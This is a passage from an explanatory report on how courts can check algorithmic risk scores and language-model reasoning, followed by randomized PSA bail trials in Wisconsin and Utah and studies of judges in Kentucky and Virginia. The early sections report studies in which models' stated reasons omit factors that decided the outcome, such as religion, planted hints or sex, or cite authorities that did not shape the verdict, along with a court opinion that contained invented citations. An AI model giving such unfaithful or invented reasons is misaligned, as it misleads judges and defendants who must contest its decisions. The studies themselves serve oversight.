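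Changing one input at a time can also make a factor look irrelevant when it isn't. For the defendant with 16 points, deleting the drug history leaves the category at "high", even though that entry added 2 points. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which several reasons are each enough for a refusal. Correcting only one of them doesn't change the outcome, so every reason looks unnecessary when tested alone. A careful reviewer therefore also has to change factors in combination.

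Language models can write counterfactuals about their own decisions, with mixed results. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models tend to suggest changes so large that the counterfactual is trivially true, and do badly when the change has to be small. For example, "With no criminal record, this defendant would be low risk" is true but useless. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found, more encouragingly, that each doubling of model size went with a rise of 12 percentage points in how often the suggested change altered the model's decision.

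Similar past cases appeal to lawyers, who are used to reasoning from precedent, but defendants with the same score can have very different records. In the Kentucky example, half of the defendant's 14 points come from a pending case. Someone with every entry in the table except the pending case and the escape conviction also scores 14, but has ten entries instead of five, including felony and violent convictions that the defendant in the example lacks. Unless the tool predicts by looking up similar cases, those cases come from a separate search, and whoever designs that search decides what counts as similar. A reviewer can repeat the search with a different definition of similarity and see whether the outcomes change. The reviewer should also ask for the outcomes of all matching cases, since a few chosen ones may be unrepresentative.

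### Reasons from a language model

A language model can produce text that resembles a judge's reasoning. A Brazilian system called INACIA uses one to sort cases by legal merit and gives specific reasons for each result (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025, *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*). These reasons are easy to read, but the model generates them in the same way as any other text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models have no access to the internal processes behind their outputs, so their explanations are unlikely to be real introspection.

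Some checks need no technical skill. A lawyer can look up the cited authorities. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) recounts how a federal judge in New Jersey withdrew an opinion in July 2025 because it contained invented quotations and cited a case that apparently never existed. A reader can also compare the stated reasons with the file. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models quiz questions with several possible answers and had them explain which one they ruled out. When a model named a specific fact as missing, such as a date of death, about 32% of the time that fact was in the text it had been given. Larger models probably make fewer such mistakes, but the check takes only a few minutes of reading.

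One easy check is to ask the model the same question again. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that the same model can give a different answer or different reasons on a second run, and a judge should know if that happens. A reviewer can also ask opposite questions, such as whether defendant A is riskier than B and whether B is riskier than A. If the model answers yes to both and gives plausible reasons each time, at least one set of reasons can't be relied on. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) treats such contradictions as evidence of unfaithful reasoning. Consistent answers are weaker evidence that the reasoning is faithful, because a model can repeat the same misleading reason every time.

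An explanation may cite real authorities and correct facts that had no influence on the answer. Testing for this requires changing the input. Under the standard in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the tester makes one change to the input and, if the decision changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that change. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) applied a similar idea to legal questions. They told seven open models to name the authority behind each verdict, and the models named the right one in 67–100% of answers. The researchers then kept the facts and replaced the authority with an unrelated one. In cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, the verdict changed only 30–77% of the time, depending on the model and the court.

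An unchanged verdict can be correct, since two articles of a treaty can lead to the same result. Sadhu and colleagues' contract questions give a cleaner comparison because they include cases where the correct answer differed between the two clauses. In those cases, models changed their answer only 50–67% of the time. Each model faced just twelve such cases, and all the models were much weaker than today's best, so the exact rates matter less than the finding that a correct citation is poor evidence of how a model reached its verdict.

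Courts face a more serious problem when a factor influences the decision but never appears in the reasons. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for such factors in loan, hiring and university admission decisions by seven models. In one test, they added a sentence about the applicant's religion to loan applications without changing the financial details. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, the model gave religion as a reason in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair of applications with the same debt-to-income ratio, it described the ratio as a decisive problem in one and acceptable in the other. A reviewer who read only one decision could not have found this bias.

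*Lie to Me* (2026) tested omissions in another way, by planting hints in questions given to 12 reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The working acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 responses where it had influenced the answer, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That is a fair criticism of the test as a measure of faithfulness, but a defendant still cannot dispute a factor that nobody has disclosed.

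The best evidence in favour of stated reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They took 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and had other language models predict their answers to 7,000 questions, with and without their explanations for a related answer. The measure is

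gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 30%, the share of errors the explanation removed (0.06 / 0.20). The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations improved predictions more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about how it decides.

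But 5–15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the two groups, the model chose to swerve. It is unclear how often such failures involve traits like sex or race. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) found that, on questions designed to reveal social bias, models' explanations left out identity-related factors regardless of how much those factors affected the answers. In Mayne and colleagues' income predictions, though, changes to education and occupation were more likely to produce misleading explanations than changes to race or sex.

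A court can treat a model's reasons as useful hints about its behaviour, but they are weak evidence about any one decision. No single test will settle whether the reasons are faithful to how the model decided, since measures of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can disagree, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out. Good tests also need lawyers, because a programmer would not necessarily know, for example, what quantity of drugs should change a judgment. For *JPO* (2026), which trains a model to predict criminal judgments, legal experts edited one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, in each of 500 cases to see whether the predicted outcome changed.

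### Readable models or explained ones

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that courts should avoid these problems by using only models simple enough to read. In Metikoš and van Domselaar's summary of her view, LIME and similar programs only approximate an opaque model, and their output should not be called an "explanation". She also argues that readable models can predict reoffending as accurately as opaque ones, though they may cost more to develop.

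Her opponents reply that complex models can find patterns that simple ones miss, so a rule against them could make some decisions less accurate. It might also exclude language models from courts. A court that cares mainly about total costs and errors could reasonably accept an opaque tool that saves a lot of time and makes few mistakes. Metikoš and van Domselaar are wary of this reasoning because it treats a defendant's ability to challenge a decision as something to trade away. They would ask whether an explanation works in practice for the person who has to contest it.

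For risk scores, Rudin has the better argument, since most tools in use are already point systems simple enough to check by hand. A vendor who wants a court to use a tool that cannot be checked this way should have to show that it is clearly more accurate on local cases. Her position is harder to apply to tools that summarise evidence or draft judgments, because no model that can do this work is small enough for a person to read. In practice, a court can either do without such a tool or check its text against the case file and the law.

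A readable model also helps only if the overseer can read it. Kentucky's table was as simple as the models Rudin recommends, but judges received only a one-word result, not the table itself.

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires judges to give reasons for their judgments and disclose relevant documents to the parties, though no case law yet settles how this applies to AI. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right covers tools that assist a judge, whereas the similar right in EU data protection law covers only fully automated decisions. *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives* (Grozdanovski, 2024) argues that in lawsuits over harm caused by AI, a fair trial needs explanations after the event as well as transparency in the design, because proof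 that a developer followed the rules does not show why the system produced a particular output.

A faithful explanation of a risk score of 14 shows where the points came from, but the duty to give reasons requires the judge to justify bail or detention. "The tool rated the defendant high risk" gives the defence nothing to answer, while "the defendant has a pending case and missed a hearing in March" gives it two facts to dispute. A Kentucky judge could have written the second sentence from the file, but could not have said whether the rating depended on a job that nobody had verified.

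Judges' stated reasons can also be unfaithful to how they actually decided. A judge might follow the score and then look in the file for facts that support it, and nobody can test for this by having the judge decide the same case afresh with one fact changed. A statement of how the score affected the decision, which Article 86 seems to require, would at least show the defence that the score is worth checking.

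### What each check requires

A judge with only the case file can compare the recorded facts with other court records and look up any law that the explanation cites. The other checks require the point table, the ability to run the system, or data on many cases.

| Check | What it can expose | Knowledge required | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare entries with the record | Wrong or outdated facts | How to read a criminal record | Case file and court records; ideally the defendant or a lawyer |
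| Look up cited facts and law | Invented quotations, false statements about the file | Legal training | Case file and a legal database |
| Recompute the score | Errors in the sum, an outdated table | Arithmetic | Point table, entries and exact score |
| Change one input, then several | Factors that the explanation omits or overstates | Arithmetic for a point table; otherwise enough law to choose a fact that should matter | Point table, or permission to run the model on edited files |
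| Repeat the explanation | Unstable answers or reasons | Very little | Ability to rerun the system on the same file |
| Compare two methods | Dependence on a reference or other hidden choice | Data science | The model and reference data |
| Predict similar cases from the explanation | Reasons that mislead | Experimental design | The model and many related cases |
| Compare outputs and outcomes across groups | Discrimination, badly chosen points or cut-offs | Statistics, including the selective labels problem | Outputs for many defendants, with outcomes and group data |

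## Field trials in Wisconsin and Utah

A reviewer can confirm that an explanation is faithful without learning whether the score behind it improves anyone's decisions. Counting how often judges follow a tool doesn't show this either, because a judge may agree with a recommendation that had no influence on the decision. In May 2018 Brian Asmus, a court commissioner in Dane County, Wisconsin, set bail for a man who had missed a court date and had three pending misdemeanor cases. Asmus called it "a close call", ordered a signature bond and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", according to the Associated Press (2019). The assessment may have changed his decision, or he may have been about to order the same bond anyway.

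Nobody can rerun a hearing without the report, so researchers withhold it in a random half of a large group of cases and compare the two halves, which should otherwise be alike. A before-and-after comparison would have been misleading in Dane County because the county made other changes around the same time. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) list these in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, including a shorter wait for a first hearing and more text-message reminders. Those changes could affect who missed court, but they applied to both halves of the trial.

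### The Wisconsin trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County staff calculated the PSA for every case in the trial but gave the judge the printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains that a clerk assigned case numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not choose which group a case went into. In both groups the judge had the officer's sworn statement. Defence lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job, family and time in the area, and prosecutors sometimes added details about the arrest or the criminal record.

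Staff calculated the PSA for both groups, so researchers could count how often the judge's decisions matched recommendations the judge had never seen. The table shows the results of Ben-Michael and colleagues' analysis of interim data on 1,891 defendants, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

| PSA recommendation | Judge's decision | Judge without PSA (943 cases) | Judge with PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
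| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Total agreement | | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge agreed with the PSA in 69.9% of cases without seeing its report, and seeing the report raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). The last column therefore doesn't show that the judge followed the PSA three times in four. Even the 69.9% overstates how similarly the judge and the PSA assessed defendants, because both favoured signature bonds. A judge who gave out the same number of signature bonds at random would have matched the PSA about 57% of the time.

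The judge ordered 705 signature bonds in each group, but the report affected who received them. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without the report and 52% with it. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, the judge ordered one in 85% of cases without the report and 89% with it. The judge therefore followed both kinds of recommendation more often with the report, and the two shifts cancelled out in the total. The 2020 analysis by Imai and colleagues also found tentative signs that the report made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with higher-risk men.

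In the first year's data, Greiner and colleagues found that the type and amount of bail varied less when the judge had the report. Consistency is valuable in a court, but it doesn't make decisions more accurate if the judge consistently repeats the tool's mistakes.

### Errors that nobody can observe

Whether these shifts were improvements depends on how each defendant would have behaved under a signature bond, which researchers can observe only for people who received one. PBS Wisconsin followed the man whom Asmus released. Two months later he came to court with no new crimes on his record, but a little over two months after that, when his cases were due for sentencing, he broke his promise to the court. If Asmus had set bail that the man could not pay, nobody would have learned how he would behave if released.

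A judge can make two kinds of error: releasing someone who is then arrested again, or imposing cash bail on someone who would not have been arrested again after release. Court records show only the first, which is an example of the selective labels problem.

Ben-Michael and colleagues get around this by comparing the two groups. Everyone who would have no new arrest after release receives either a correct release or needless bail, so

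correct releases + needless bail = people who would have no new arrest if released.

Random assignment makes the combined rate of correct releases and needless bail the same in both groups, apart from chance. If correct releases rise by one percentage point when the judge sees the PSA, needless bail must fall by one point. Researchers can calculate this change without knowing how common needless bail is.

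In the 2020 analysis, which used a slightly earlier version of the data, 943 defendants had their cases decided without the report. Of these, 494 received a signature bond and had no new arrest, while 211 received one and were arrested again. With the report, the figures were 503 and 202 out of 948. The share released without a new arrest rose from 52.4% to 53.1%, so needless bail fell by about 0.7 points. The share released and then arrested fell by about 1.1 points. The two kinds of error combined fell by slightly less than two points, but in groups of this size chance could easily produce a difference of up to seven points in either direction.

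Using updated data and adjusting for defendants' characteristics, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change in either kind of error, and they describe their estimates as relatively precise. The report also did not clearly help the judge choose which recommendations to override. They then looked for types of case in which the report might help. The best rule they found would provide it only when both risk scores were fairly high and the violence flag was present, and would reduce errors by only about one percentage point.

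### The tool without the judge

No defendant in the trial had bail set by the PSA alone, but the table of the judge's decisions limits what could have happened if the PSA had set it. In the group without the report, the judge ordered signature bonds for 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and their later behaviour is on record. The judge also imposed cash bail on 89 people for whom the PSA recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows how they would have behaved on one. Following the PSA would have spared at most 89 people needless bail. It would also have imposed needless bail on everyone among the 195 who had no new arrest, a group larger than 89 unless over 54% of the 195 were arrested again.

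Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated such limits formally. They found that the PSA alone would have produced substantially more needless cash bail than the judge did, with no significant difference overall in releases followed by an arrest. Their results favour the judge over the tool if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest. Below that ratio, the data favour neither.

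In a Harvard news article about the work of Ben-Michael and colleagues, co-author James Greiner suggested that the tool was set too harshly and that recalibration could fix this. The county might be able to recalibrate its local framework without changing the PSA's points. A judge who rejects a cash bail recommendation may therefore still accept the score itself.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, an open language model from 2024. They gave it each defendant's PSA inputs and asked whether to impose cash bail. Its recommendations would have led to substantially more needless bail than the judge's decisions. This result is now mainly of historical interest, because current models are much stronger and Llama 3 received neither the officers' statements nor the lawyers' arguments. The method still applies because it needs only a recommendation for each past case, so researchers could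 test a current model on the same cases without letting it decide anything.

### Why outcomes did not change

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, reported results for the full 30 months. Providing the PSA report again moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 for a new arrest, 45% received signature bonds when the report was available and 58% when it was not. Most of this difference was offset by more defendants receiving bail of $500 or less.

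Before their cases ended, 28% of defendants in the PSA group and 27% in the other group had new criminal activity on record. The groups did not differ significantly in violent offences, missed hearings, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

The researchers offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. First, the PSA may not have separated high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. Second, cash bail may rarely have changed defendants' behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave under a signature bond but not under cash bail. If that is right, even a judge who found every error in the scores could prevent few crimes by setting bail differently. Such a judge could still spare people needless bail, so a study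 that counts only new crimes would leave out much of what a good overseer can achieve.

The county ended randomization before these results were available. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from 3 January 2020 staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody.

### The Utah trial

The Utah judges decided from paper files, without a hearing, so a PSA report made up a larger share of what they had to read. Imai and colleagues assigned each defendant to one group for the whole trial, so a judge who received the PSA after a person's first arrest also received it after any later one. The trial excluded people with out-of-state records that Utah's software could not read. The analysis covers 9,855 first arrests. The table's percentages for cash bail that matched the PSA were calculated by subtraction,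 and the last two columns give the share of each row's defendants who were arrested again within two years.

| PSA recommendation | Judge's decision | Cases without PSA | Cases with PSA | New arrest, without PSA | New arrest, with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 13.3% | 18.0% | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| Release | Cash bail | 52.7% | 46.1% | 14.0% | 14.8% |
| No release | Release | 5.0% | 5.6% | 17.4% | 15.9% |
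| No release | Cash bail | 29.0% | 30.3% | 23.1% | 23.9% |

In Utah, judges released people without cash bail in 23.6% of cases when they had the PSA report, compared with 18.3% when they didn't, and their agreement with the PSA rose from 42.3% to 48.3%. They agreed with the tool far less often than the judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, but the report influenced them about as much, raising agreement by 6.0 percentage points compared with 5.6 in Dane County. The tool therefore didn't matter much more in Wisconsin, despite the higher agreement rate there.

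The direction of disagreement also differed, with the PSA usually harsher than the judges in Dane County but more lenient than them in Utah. Almost all of the change in Utah judges' decisions was towards leniency. When the PSA recommended release, judges released 20% of defendants without the report and 28% with it. When it did not, they released about 15% without the report and 16% with it. Judges who saw a recommendation to release still imposed cash bail 72% of the time. These modest effects are consistent with Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, which found that such tools had a "modest or nonexistent" impact on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

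The method from Wisconsin can roughly estimate whether the extra releases were good decisions. With the PSA, correct releases rose from 16.1 to 20.6 per 100 defendants, which means needless bail fell by 4.5. Releases followed by a new arrest rose from 2.2 to 3.0. If both errors count equally, judges with the PSA made between three and four fewer errors per 100 cases, which is more than chance would plausibly explain.

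Utah's result is better than Dane County's, but it doesn't show that the judges became better at predicting which defendants would be rearrested. About 16% of the extra releases ended in a new arrest, close to the rate among all defendants in the trial. That estimate is imprecise because it depends on fewer than one additional arrest per 100 defendants, but it suggests that releasing more people at random might have worked about as well. Without the report, Utah judges imposed cash bail on about four in five defendants, most of whom had no new arrest, so almost any push towards release would have reduced errors on this measure.

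### Would bail change anything?

The measure also assumes that cash bail is the right decision for anyone who would be arrested again after release. Imai and colleagues object that this is true only if bail would prevent the arrest. They divide defendants into four types according to what would happen under each decision.

| Type | After release | After cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
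| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest |
| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest |

A risk score forecasts behaviour after release, so it cannot distinguish preventable cases from hopeless ones, or safe cases from those in which bail would backfire. A triage score would estimate how likely the defendant is to belong to each of these four types.

The difference can reverse a decision. Let p₀ be the chance of a new arrest after release and p₁ the chance after cash bail. Set the cost of a crime after release at 1, and let c be the cost of imposing bail and k the cost of a crime committed after bail. In the simplest version of the framework, cash bail is worthwhile if

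p₀ − k·p₁ > c.

A decision rule based on a risk score treats k as zero, in effect ignoring crimes committed after bail, and recommends bail whenever p₀ > c. Suppose that c is 0.2, k is 1, and two defendants each have a 40% chance of a new arrest after release. Bail would cut that chance to 10% for one of them and leave it at 40% for the other. The risk score recommends bail for both, since 0.4 is more than 0.2. The fuller rule recommends bail only for the first defendant, for whom the benefit is 0.3. For the second it is zero. (These numbers are invented.)

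Imai and colleagues also allow for regret, an extra penalty when a different decision would have ended well. Regret is greatest when a judge imposes bail on someone who would not have been arrested again after release. How much regret should count is a value judgement, and they think decision-makers should make it openly.

Nobody can observe the same defendant under both decisions, so the researchers compare defendants who had similar files but received different decisions. The comparison is fair only if the files contain everything that affected both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour. Imai and colleagues consider this plausible in Utah because they obtained the material the judges saw, and no lawyer could add anything at a hearing. They used a language model to turn the officers' statements into data for the comparison, but it made no bail decisions. The assumption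 is harder to defend in Dane County, where the judge also heard from lawyers and the researchers had no complete record of what they said.

The results do not show that judges always do better with the PSA, or always without it. The more harmful cash bail is assumed to be, the wider the range of other assumptions under which decisions made with the PSA are better. This is expected when the report makes harsh judges more lenient. Under other assumptions, the comparison is inconclusive. The best policy can also involve much less cash bail when the calculation considers whether bail would change the outcome, for example by preventing a missed hearing.

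Imai and colleagues used this method to evaluate decisions and did not build a triage score for courts. Without such a score, an overseer might check every entry in a PSA report, correctly conclude that a defendant is high risk, and still impose bail that has no effect.

### What the trials left constant

The two trials cover more than 11,000 defendants but probably only a few judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the "same human judge" as deciding with and without the PSA in Dane County, and Harvard's news article also refers to a single judge, but Danser and colleagues write of "Commissioners" in the plural. The Utah paper also refers to "the same judge", but that trial took place in four counties, so several people presumably took part. Having more defendants makes the estimates for these judges more precise but doesn't show how other judges would respond, and judges differ in how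 well they use their discretion. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) addresses this problem by adding several simulated judges with different biases to the Dane County data to see how the estimated effect of the PSA changes.

A judge who reads PSA reports in half of all cases may also start to apply the same reasoning in the other half, which would make the report's measured influence too small. Imai and colleagues limited their Wisconsin analysis to first arrests to reduce this spillover, and presented evidence that it was not a problem.

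In Dane County the prosecutor and the defence lawyer also had the PSA whenever the judge did. The trial therefore measured the effect of giving the report to all three, and some of its influence may have come through the lawyers' arguments. The analysis also assumes that the report affected defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision. Asmus mentioned the PSA aloud in court, so at least one defendant knew about it. That would violate the assumption only if knowing about the PSA changed how defendants behaved, which seems unlikely. In Utah there was no hearing at which defendants could have found out.

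Neither trial varied the judges' training, the time they had for each case or the explanation in the report. The printouts in both places listed the facts behind the scores, so the trials cannot show whether judges used that list or would have decided the same way with the recommendation alone. Comparing Utah with Wisconsin cannot isolate the value of a hearing either, because the judges, defendants and local frameworks all differed. The size of the effects is a poor guide to more complex AI, since a persuasive written explanation might influence a judge much more than a table of scores.

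Researchers could study these conditions in the same way, by randomly assigning judges to training or by including the list of facts in only half of the reports. The Access to Justice Lab's *A2J PSA RCT Update* (2018) outlines one such trial in Salt Lake County, Utah. The lab, a Harvard group that worked on the Dane County trial, planned to supply defendants' answers from pretrial interviews in a random selection of cases, to test whether the PSA and the answers together led to better outcomes than the PSA alone.

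## Court records on how far judges follow recommendations

Few courts have let researchers withhold risk reports at random, but many more have kept records from before and after they adopted a tool. Although these records cover far more judges than the trials in Wisconsin and Utah did, they are harder to interpret because other things change at the same time. Occasionally a change in the law creates a fair comparison by accident, as happened in Kentucky in June 2011.

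### Kentucky adds a recommendation

Before House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011, Kentucky judges could already hear whether the state's point system rated a defendant low, moderate or high risk. The bill added a recommendation to release people with low or moderate ratings without money bail. It made no recommendation for high ratings and did not change the scoring. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013 to estimate how the recommendation itself affected judges' decisions.

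Judges set bail by phone within a day of booking. A pretrial officer described the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge decided in a few minutes. A judge who departed from the recommendation only had to give the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

The legislature was asking judges for a large change. About 90% of cases had low or moderate ratings, but before the law judges released only about a third of defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching existing practice would have covered scores below 4, while the legislature's covered scores below 14.

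After House Bill 463, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31% among low- and moderate-risk cases, with no similar rise among high-risk cases. Under the law, police also had to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. Albright excluded those offences so that a change in who was arrested would not look like a change in judges' behaviour.

A second comparison is between defendants just below and just above the cut-off. Someone with 13 points and someone with 14 had almost the same predicted risk, but only the first received the recommendation. The defendant with 13 points also had the milder label, and defendants just above the cut-off were more likely to have a prior felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright measured the gap in release rates at the cut-off before and after the law and took the change as the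 effect of the recommendation. The table gives these gaps in percentage points, along with those at the lower cut-off, where the rating changes but the recommendation does not.

| Cut-off | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate (5 or 6 points) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Moderate to high (13 or 14 points) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |

Judges released 16% of defendants with 14 points without money bail, so a change of 6.2 points is an increase of almost 40%.

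The lower cut-off helps with a remaining problem. Before the law, officers and judges could choose whether to discuss the rating, and afterwards they had to. Some judges may therefore have been responding to a rating they had not previously heard. At the lower cut-off the gap before the law was about 80% as large as the gap after it, which suggests that judges had heard the rating in about 80% of cases. If L is the effect of the label "moderate" instead of "high", then

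effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.2 × L.

Because the gap before the law was 6.5 points, L can be at most about 8.1. The recommendation therefore raised release without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30–40%. Earlier versions of the paper gave less conservative estimates of 50%, in Albright's 2024 draft of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, and 40%, in another draft.

The range still depends on assumptions, mainly that judges heard the rating equally often at both cut-offs. The data from before the law also cover less than three months, so those gaps are imprecise. But the two comparisons use different cases as a baseline, and both show a substantial effect.

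### Better prediction or cover against blame

Albright sets out two theories of why a recommendation might change a judge's decision. It might give the judge information about the defendant's risk, or reduce the blame the judge expects if the defendant misbehaves.

The second theory starts from the public seeing only one kind of mistake. In August 2018, a Kentucky judge set bail at $7,500 for Keith White, who faced drug and gun charges. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before trial, according to McKay. Nobody can prove that he would have come to court if released, so the judge's decision can't be shown to be a mistake. But when a judge releases someone without bail, a missed hearing or a new arrest goes on the record.

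Albright's model turns this into a rule. Let m be the chance that a defendant released without money bail misses court or is arrested again, and B the blame that the judge would then face. Let d be the chance that money bail leads to detention, and D the cost to the judge of detaining someone. The judge sets money bail if

d × D < m × B.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that d is 0.5, D is 1, m is 0.2 and B is 4. The judge sets money bail, because 0.5 is less than 0.8. If a recommendation matters only as information, adding one changes nothing, because the judge already knows the rating and m stays at 0.2. But if the recommendation shifts some of the blame to the legislature, B might fall to 2. The right-hand side is then 0.4, so the judge releases the defendant even though their view of the risk hasn't changed.

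The increase in releases counts against the first theory. For a stricter test, Albright looked at misdemeanor defendants with a score of zero, who were 7% of the sample. A judge on the phone could hear at once that such a person had no record, so a "low" rating added no information. Their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Other explanations remain possible. The ratings only ranked defendants, so a judge who didn't know what chance of a missed hearing "moderate" stood for might have taken the recommendation as a sign that the chance was lower than they had thought. The result for people with no record makes this less likely. Judges may also have complied because they felt bound to respect a new law, or because departing meant giving a reason. Albright had no direct measure of blame and describes the results as consistent with reduced liability.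 The data don't support a much stronger claim. The supporting evidence is anecdotal. For example, during New York's bail reforms, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

The Kentucky study shows that a recommendation can change judges' decisions without improving their knowledge. If judges follow a tool more often after a reform, that does not establish that they have become better at assessing its output.

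### Who benefited from the recommendation

The recommendation was the same for everyone with a given rating, but judges did not apply it equally. In the 2024 draft, Albright found that before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores were granted release without money bail at similar rates, about 30% and 31%. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. The gap also appeared between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

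Black defendants had somewhat higher scores on average. If judges had followed the recommendation whenever there was one and set money bail in all other cases, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. The actual difference was 9.3 percentage points.

The gap came mostly from differences between judges and much less from individual judges treating Black and white defendants differently. Kentucky elects its judges, who work in particular counties. In over half the counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful the share is above 30%. When Albright estimated each judge's response to the recommendation separately, the racial gap shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges whose caseloads had a Black share 10 percentage points higher responded to the recommendation about 4 percentage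 points less.

Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may expect the recommendation to give them less political cover. This is plausible, but these counties also differ in other ways. The link between a judge's caseload and response was no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for whether the county was rural. Whatever the reason, a defendant with 8 points had a better chance of avoiding money bail in one county than in another, even with the same tool and recommendation.

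### The effect fades

The law professor Megan Stevenson studied the same Kentucky law in 2018, using records that covered a longer period. According to The Intercept (2020), she found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, with a larger increase for people with low and moderate ratings. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared, and Stevenson told the outlet that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

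Part of the decline may have another cause, since Kentucky replaced its own point system with the PSA in July 2013. Still, the decline is hard to reconcile with the worry that people rely more on a tool as they get used to it. It would be easier to explain if judges followed recommendations to protect themselves from blame, because they could stop believing in that protection. A judge who follows a recommendation and later sees the released defendant in the local news may find that voters blame the judge anyway. Nobody has tested this explanation with the Kentucky records.

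A similar decline occurred in Virginia, which added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. For nonviolent felonies, the guidelines recommended diverting defendants from jail or prison if they scored below a cut-off. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges changed their sentencing in response, but that the tool produced no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

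Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 working paper compares defendants just below and just above the cut-off for a diversion recommendation. Those just below it, who barely qualified, were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Even so, judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

The comparison at the cut-off doesn't show what judges would have done without the tool, so it can't show whether the tool changed sentencing overall. To measure that, Stevenson and Doleac compared how sentencing changed over time for defendants who were eligible for a risk score and for those who were not. Jail and prison time shifted from people with low scores to people with high scores, and the total stayed the same. In theory this should have reduced crime, but they found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also appeared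 to use the scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that judges did not find them useful.

The judges may have had good reason to depart from the recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac tried to build a better instrument from the same data, and even under ideal conditions the predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. The scores could still sort many defendants into higher and lower risk groups, but it is unclear how much this added to what a judge already knew from reading the file.

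### Overrides that are not corrections

The main reason Virginia's tool did not cut crime seems to be that judges wanted something different from what it measured. Age is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young defendants get high scores. But courts have long been more lenient with young people because they regard them as less culpable.

Stevenson and Doleac estimate that adopting the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants and lengthened their sentences by 12%. If judges had followed every recommendation, those figures would have been 15 points and 53%. Judges therefore spared young defendants most of this harm by departing from the recommendations.

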